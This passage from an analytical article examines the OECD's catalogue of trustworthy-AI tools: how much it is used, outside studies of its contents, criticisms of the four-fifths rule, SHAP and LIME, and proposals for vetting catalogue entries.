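*Trustworthy AI* (2021), a survey article, also borrowed the three types within months of the OECD paper. According to the article, each tool mainly serves one requirement and one stage of the lifecycle, so anyone building a complete system has to select and combine several. By contrast, respondents to the OECD's 2020 survey had marked about three stages per submission, perhaps partly because people see a wider use for their own work than outsiders do.

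Companies have a more commercial interest in the catalogue. Holistic AI, which sells AI audits and risk management software, announced that the OECD had "accepted" five of its offerings and introduced the list as "approved tools". One is an open-source library, and the others include bias audits for a New York City law and a platform for managing AI risk. The announcement ends by inviting readers to contact the company. Holistic AI can fairly say that the OECD reviewed and published its submissions, but a customer could easily misread "approved" to mean that the OECD had examined the audits and found them good.

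### How much the catalogue is used

There is little evidence of how many people use the catalogue or what they do with it. On the catalogue's main pages, the OECD does not report how many people visit, how often they follow a link to a tool or how many use cases they have submitted. Any of these figures would be more informative than the number of tools, which can grow through automatic collection even if nobody visits the site.

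In the summary of its 2024 report to ministers, the OECD noted that the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty had adopted its definition of an AI system, and that NIST had used its framework for classifying AI systems, but it did not mention the tools framework. Use of the catalogue is harder to trace than use of the definition, because lawmakers copy a definition into a text, while a developer who finds a bias toolkit through the OECD has no reason to record where they found it. Even so, the tools framework's influence on policy looks modest by comparison.

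Later OECD projects seem to draw on the tools framework only loosely. *Advancing accountability in AI* (2023), an OECD report on managing AI risks, lists the AI Principles, the system lifecycle and the classification framework as foundations in its abstract, but not the tools framework. The report does have a practical connection to the catalogue, since it identifies tools for defining, assessing, treating and governing risks, and Perset had included the catalogue in a diagram of the same four steps.

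The OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, launched in 2026, has a different audience from the catalogue. Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes a website that helps policymakers set priorities and search for examples of policy from other countries. The article traces the toolkit to the OECD AI Principles and doesn't mention the framework or the catalogue. The OECD also lists the toolkit and the catalogue separately on its website. A ministry drafting an AI strategy would probably start with the toolkit, while a team testing a model for bias would still need the catalogue.

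## What outside studies of the catalogue found

Two outside studies examined the catalogue's contents, but neither tested whether the tools work. Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues counted the entries by subject and type in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks, and the Implementation* (2026). Kaye and Dixon of the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, searched the entries for three disputed methods.

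### Subjects and types of tool

The catalogue listed 938 tools on 17 July 2025. Of these, 24 were trust marks, which are labels or certificates for AI systems or organisations that meet stated criteria. The researchers counted how many tools carried the OECD's label for each objective, such as fairness or privacy.

Transparency was the most common objective among the tools, followed by fairness and robustness. Far fewer tools dealt with explainability or digital security, and very few with environmental sustainability. Educational tools were the least common type.

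| Type of tool | Most common objectives | Objectives with few tools |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Transparency, robustness, fairness | Explainability, security |
| Procedural | Transparency, fairness, privacy | Sustainability, explainability, data governance, security |
| Educational | Transparency, privacy, fairness, human agency and control | Explainability, data governance, security, sustainability |

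Privacy is a leading objective for two of the three types of tools, but the 2021 framework had no grade for it, so the newer field for objectives fills a gap.

The shortage of explainability tools is harder to interpret, because someone labelling a program that explains a model's predictions could reasonably choose transparency, explainability or both. The OECD also lists some well-known explanation methods as metrics, so a count of tools leaves them out.

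The security gap may have narrowed since the July 2025 count. Of the 20 newest entries on the OECD's list in mid-November 2026, six were mainly about securing AI systems, for example against hidden instructions or attempts to get round a model's safeguards. None was about environmental impact. Twenty entries are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest the count may already be out of date.

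### From the catalogue to the wider world

Papademas and colleagues rely on the OECD's labels and acknowledge that its rules for inclusion limit their results. They still draw wider conclusions from the counts, suggesting, for instance, that many companies may not be investing in ethics training for their staff.

This inference is risky because the OECD adds technical tools from GitHub automatically. Suppose contributors submit 200 technical, 200 procedural and 100 educational tools, so that educational tools make up 20% of the catalogue. If a program then adds another 400 technical tools, the educational share falls to 11%, even though the number of educational tools hasn't changed.

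But automatic collection cannot explain the whole pattern. Procedural and educational tools both depend on submissions, yet there are fewer educational ones. Transparency and fairness are the most common subjects among both procedural and technical tools. They also led in the OECD's 2020 survey, which did not use automatic collection, so the strong interest in them is probably real.

The evidence for a shortage of training is weaker, because a company has little reason to list an internal ethics course in a public catalogue, and a university may not think of its course as a "tool". A survey of the training AI developers have received would be much better evidence.

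### The 24 trust marks

The study's findings on lifecycle stages and target users are based only on the 24 trust marks, which make up 2.6% of the tools. These marks most often cover testing and monitoring, and much less often planning or data collection. They are mainly for data scientists, developers and business leaders, and often require programming or data management skills. Few are for policymakers or public bodies.

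In their abstract, the researchers apply the finding on late stages to "most tools and certifications", but their evidence supports it only for certifications. These probably focus on the later stages because a certifier usually needs a working system to inspect. By contrast, respondents to the 2020 survey, who described many kinds of initiative, marked all six stages about equally often.

The researchers' recommendation to include design-stage criteria in trust marks is still sensible. Such criteria would include a record of how ethical concerns affected design decisions. If a hiring model's training records are biased, the developer can fix the problem more cheaply before training than after an auditor finds it.

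### The four-fifths rule

Kaye and Dixon reviewed research on fairness and explainability, interviewed specialists, and checked which governance tools mention, recommend or contain any of three methods that researchers have criticised. They call the problematic uses of these methods "off-label", by analogy with prescribing a drug for a purpose that regulators have not approved.

The first method is the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on employee selection issued in 1978. It divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. US enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of male applicants and 42% of female applicants, the ratio is 42/60, or 0.70, below the threshold. The employer would have to hire at least 48% of the female applicants to reach it.

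Even in US hiring, the rule is only a first check. Under the guidelines, a gap smaller than the threshold may still amount to adverse impact, and a larger one may not. When numbers are small, a single hire can change the result. A firm that hires three of five men and two of five women has a ratio of 0.67, but hiring one more woman would bring it to 1. In June 2023 the chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission warned employers against relying on the threshold alone.

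Software that applies the 80% threshold automatically can lose this context, and the problem is worse outside hiring. Suppose a disease is twice as common in older people as in younger ones. An accurate screening model would flag older people about twice as often, giving a ratio of about 0.50. Raising the ratio to 0.80 would mean missing more cases among older people or causing more false alarms among younger ones.

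Passing the test also does not show that a company has complied with another country's law. A British report in the OECD's catalogue found that tools for auditing AI in recruitment often fail to ensure compliance with UK equality law.

Kaye and Dixon found three catalogue entries linked to the rule: the University of Chicago's bias-auditing toolkit Aequitas, IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, and BlackBoxAuditing.

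### SHAP and LIME

The other two methods explain why a model produced a particular result. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a method from game theory for measuring each player's contribution to a group's result. It treats the model's inputs as the players.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and debt. It gives an average applicant a score of 50 and another applicant 90. If the second applicant's income is considered first, it raises the score from 50 to 70, and their low debt then raises it to 90. If debt is considered first, it raises the score to 60, and income then raises it to 90. SHAP averages the two orders, so it credits income with 25 points and debt with 15. A model with many inputs has far too many orders to try, so software usually has to estimate the averages or use a shortcut.

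LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, creates many slightly altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Because it chooses the copies at random, a second run on the same case can produce a different explanation.

Both methods work with almost any model, which helps to explain their popularity. Kaye and Dixon object mainly that the methods describe a complex model in simpler terms and can therefore mislead. With SHAP, the developer must also decide which inputs to count, which affects the answer. Other researchers have shown that a developer can design a model so that both methods give misleading explanations.

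People also misread the results. In one survey that Kaye and Dixon cite, many data scientists who used SHAP-based tools could not accurately describe what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools partly because they were popular. In the lending example, an applicant might think the 25 points for income show how much a pay rise would improve the score, which SHAP does not measure.

Not everyone rejects these methods. The Alan Turing Institute's *SHapley Additive exPlanations* suggests using SHAP to explain why a model flagged a customer as likely to leave, or to audit a loan model for fairness. A use case in the catalogue, the OECD's *Nvidia* (2023), presents SHAP as a popular way to explain credit risk models, though Nvidia sells the chips that run such software. Kaye and Dixon acknowledge that researchers and practitioners disagree. Some of the critics they cite see benefits in SHAP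 and mainly warn against misapplying it.

### What the Forum's counts show

In their findings, Kaye and Dixon refer to at least 12 items in the catalogue with problematic methods. Elsewhere they count nine items that use SHAP, three that use LIME and three that use the four-fifths rule, and they list all 15 in an appendix. The lower total matches the SHAP and LIME items alone.

Their best-known figure, 38%, comes from 18 governance tools they examined in detail, mostly from national governments. They found at least one of the three methods in seven of them. The whole OECD catalogue counts as one of those seven, so 38% is not the share of catalogue entries with a problem, which was probably much lower. Fifteen entries would be less than 2% of the 938 tools listed in July 2025, although the catalogue has changed since 2023 and some of the 15 were metrics.

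In *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, a news article for a privacy professionals' association, Andrews reported that more than a third of the 18 tools had "critical flaws". That overstates the evidence, because a tool could be counted among the seven just for mentioning a method. Chile's standard terms for buying AI systems are among the seven because they name LIME as a possible way to explain a model. Yet Kaye and Dixon praise the same terms for asking the public buyer, not the vendor, to choose suitable fairness measures. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidance is also among the seven, although a related document warns that explanation methods may introduce bias of their own.

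The catalogue entries are just as mixed. AI Fairness 360 is on the list because the documentation for one of its bias-reduction algorithms cites research that uses the 80% threshold. A data scientist could use the toolkit regularly without ever running that algorithm. According to the OECD's entry, Data Shapley estimates how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. It doesn't explain individual predictions, so the main objections to SHAP don't directly apply to it.

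Kaye and Dixon established that the catalogue included methods with serious, published criticisms. They did not trace anyone who had used a listed tool and caused harm. Knowing about the criticisms helps a developer choose a tool, even if the method turns out to suit the job.

Kaye and Dixon also have ties to the OECD, so their study is not a fully outside view. Dixon belonged to the expert group that helped draft the OECD AI Principles, and both are members of the OECD's expert network. They know the organisation well and have no obvious reason to treat it harshly. They urge the OECD to develop best practice for all such catalogues, and they may be inclined to favour a larger role for it.

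### The OECD's reply

Karine Perset, replying for the OECD, told Andrews that the organisation knew of the concerns and agreed with them, but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. She also said the OECD was working on a way for people to report potential problems with a tool.

There is little sign that the OECD built a dedicated way to report faults in entries in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. On its *Aequitas* page in December 2025, the OECD invited users to add a use case but showed no option for reporting a fault, and it did not warn about the four-fifths rule. In February 2026, the SHAP page had a link for modifying the entry, which might serve for corrections. The OECD's FAQ has a general contact link. People can presumably report problems by these routes, but readers of an entry cannot see whether anyone has.

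More than two years after the Forum published its report, the SHAP entry called the method "theoretically sound" and displayed over 18,000 citations, with no mention of its limits. It also listed "feature independence" among the desirable properties that SHAP satisfies, an error a specialist could have corrected in a few minutes. Independence between inputs is an assumption behind some common ways of calculating SHAP values, and real data often violate it. Income and debt, for example, tend to be related.

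### How much a host should check

Kaye and Dixon argue that organisations hosting such catalogues are gatekeepers, responsible for ensuring that the tools are fit for purpose. Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kaye called for better evaluation before publication, especially by influential bodies such as the OECD, which governments look to for guidance.

The OECD sees the catalogue mainly as a place for others to share tools. It says in its disclosures that unaffiliated third parties supplied most of the content. Like the OECD, the UK government disclaimed endorsement of the tools in its collection of AI assurance case studies. Strict checks could exclude small developers who cannot afford to validate their tools.

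The OECD's argument is weaker for software that it collects from GitHub, because it selected those tools itself and so bears more responsibility for their appearing in the catalogue.

Kaye and Dixon propose an adapted version of the 2021 framework to improve the information in catalogues. It has ten headings instead of seven dimensions, with additions drawn partly from product documentation standards and from consumer safety and data laws. The main additions are below, alongside their closest equivalents on the catalogue's use-case pages or in the OECD's submission form, *Submit a tool to the Catalogue of Tools & Metrics*.

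| Proposed field | What a user would learn | Closest equivalent in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Context of use | Which decisions and settings the tool suits | Background and objectives |
| Validity and reliability | Whether it measures what it should, and does so consistently | No dedicated section |
| User reviews and ratings | How well it worked for others | Use cases, without ratings |
| Data policy | What happens to data that users enter | No dedicated section |
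| Conflicts of interest | Who funded the tool and who gains from its use | Contributor's relation to the tool |

For Aequitas, a context field could record that the 80% threshold comes from US employment rules, and a validity field could list studies of how well the test detects discrimination. Both would help a hospital or a European employer much more than another grade for relevance to fairness. However, the adapted version leaves out the original fields for expected benefits and enforcement mechanisms. The enforcement field is worth keeping because it shows whether anything obliges a company to act on a bad result.

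The proposed fields also differ greatly in how much work they require. Contributors could describe a tool's context, funding and data policy themselves, and OECD staff could check that the answers were complete. Establishing validity takes much more work. If a basic check took one person a day, checking 938 tools would take that person more than four years. Testing each tool for a week would take more than 20 years, and many tools would have changed before the testing was finished.

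Checking methods instead of entries would take far less work. One note on SHAP, one on LIME and one on the four-fifths rule could cover all 15 entries the Forum identified. Each could summarise the main criticisms and explain where researchers disagree, so the OECD would not have to declare a method good or bad. The OECD lacks the staff to test every tool, but that is a poor reason to omit warnings it has already accepted as fair.

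The World Privacy Forum's later paper, *How AI Governance Tools Put Policy into Practice in Canada and Chile*, describes a shift towards observing governance tools in use. Kaye (2025), in *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis*, compared how tools from Canada, Chile and Singapore work in practice. She still wants tools to be adequately assessed before release, but concludes that some shortcomings may become clear only once people use them.

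This makes users' reports more important. The OECD's use case form is one way to collect them, but in December 2025 the OECD had no use cases for Aequitas.
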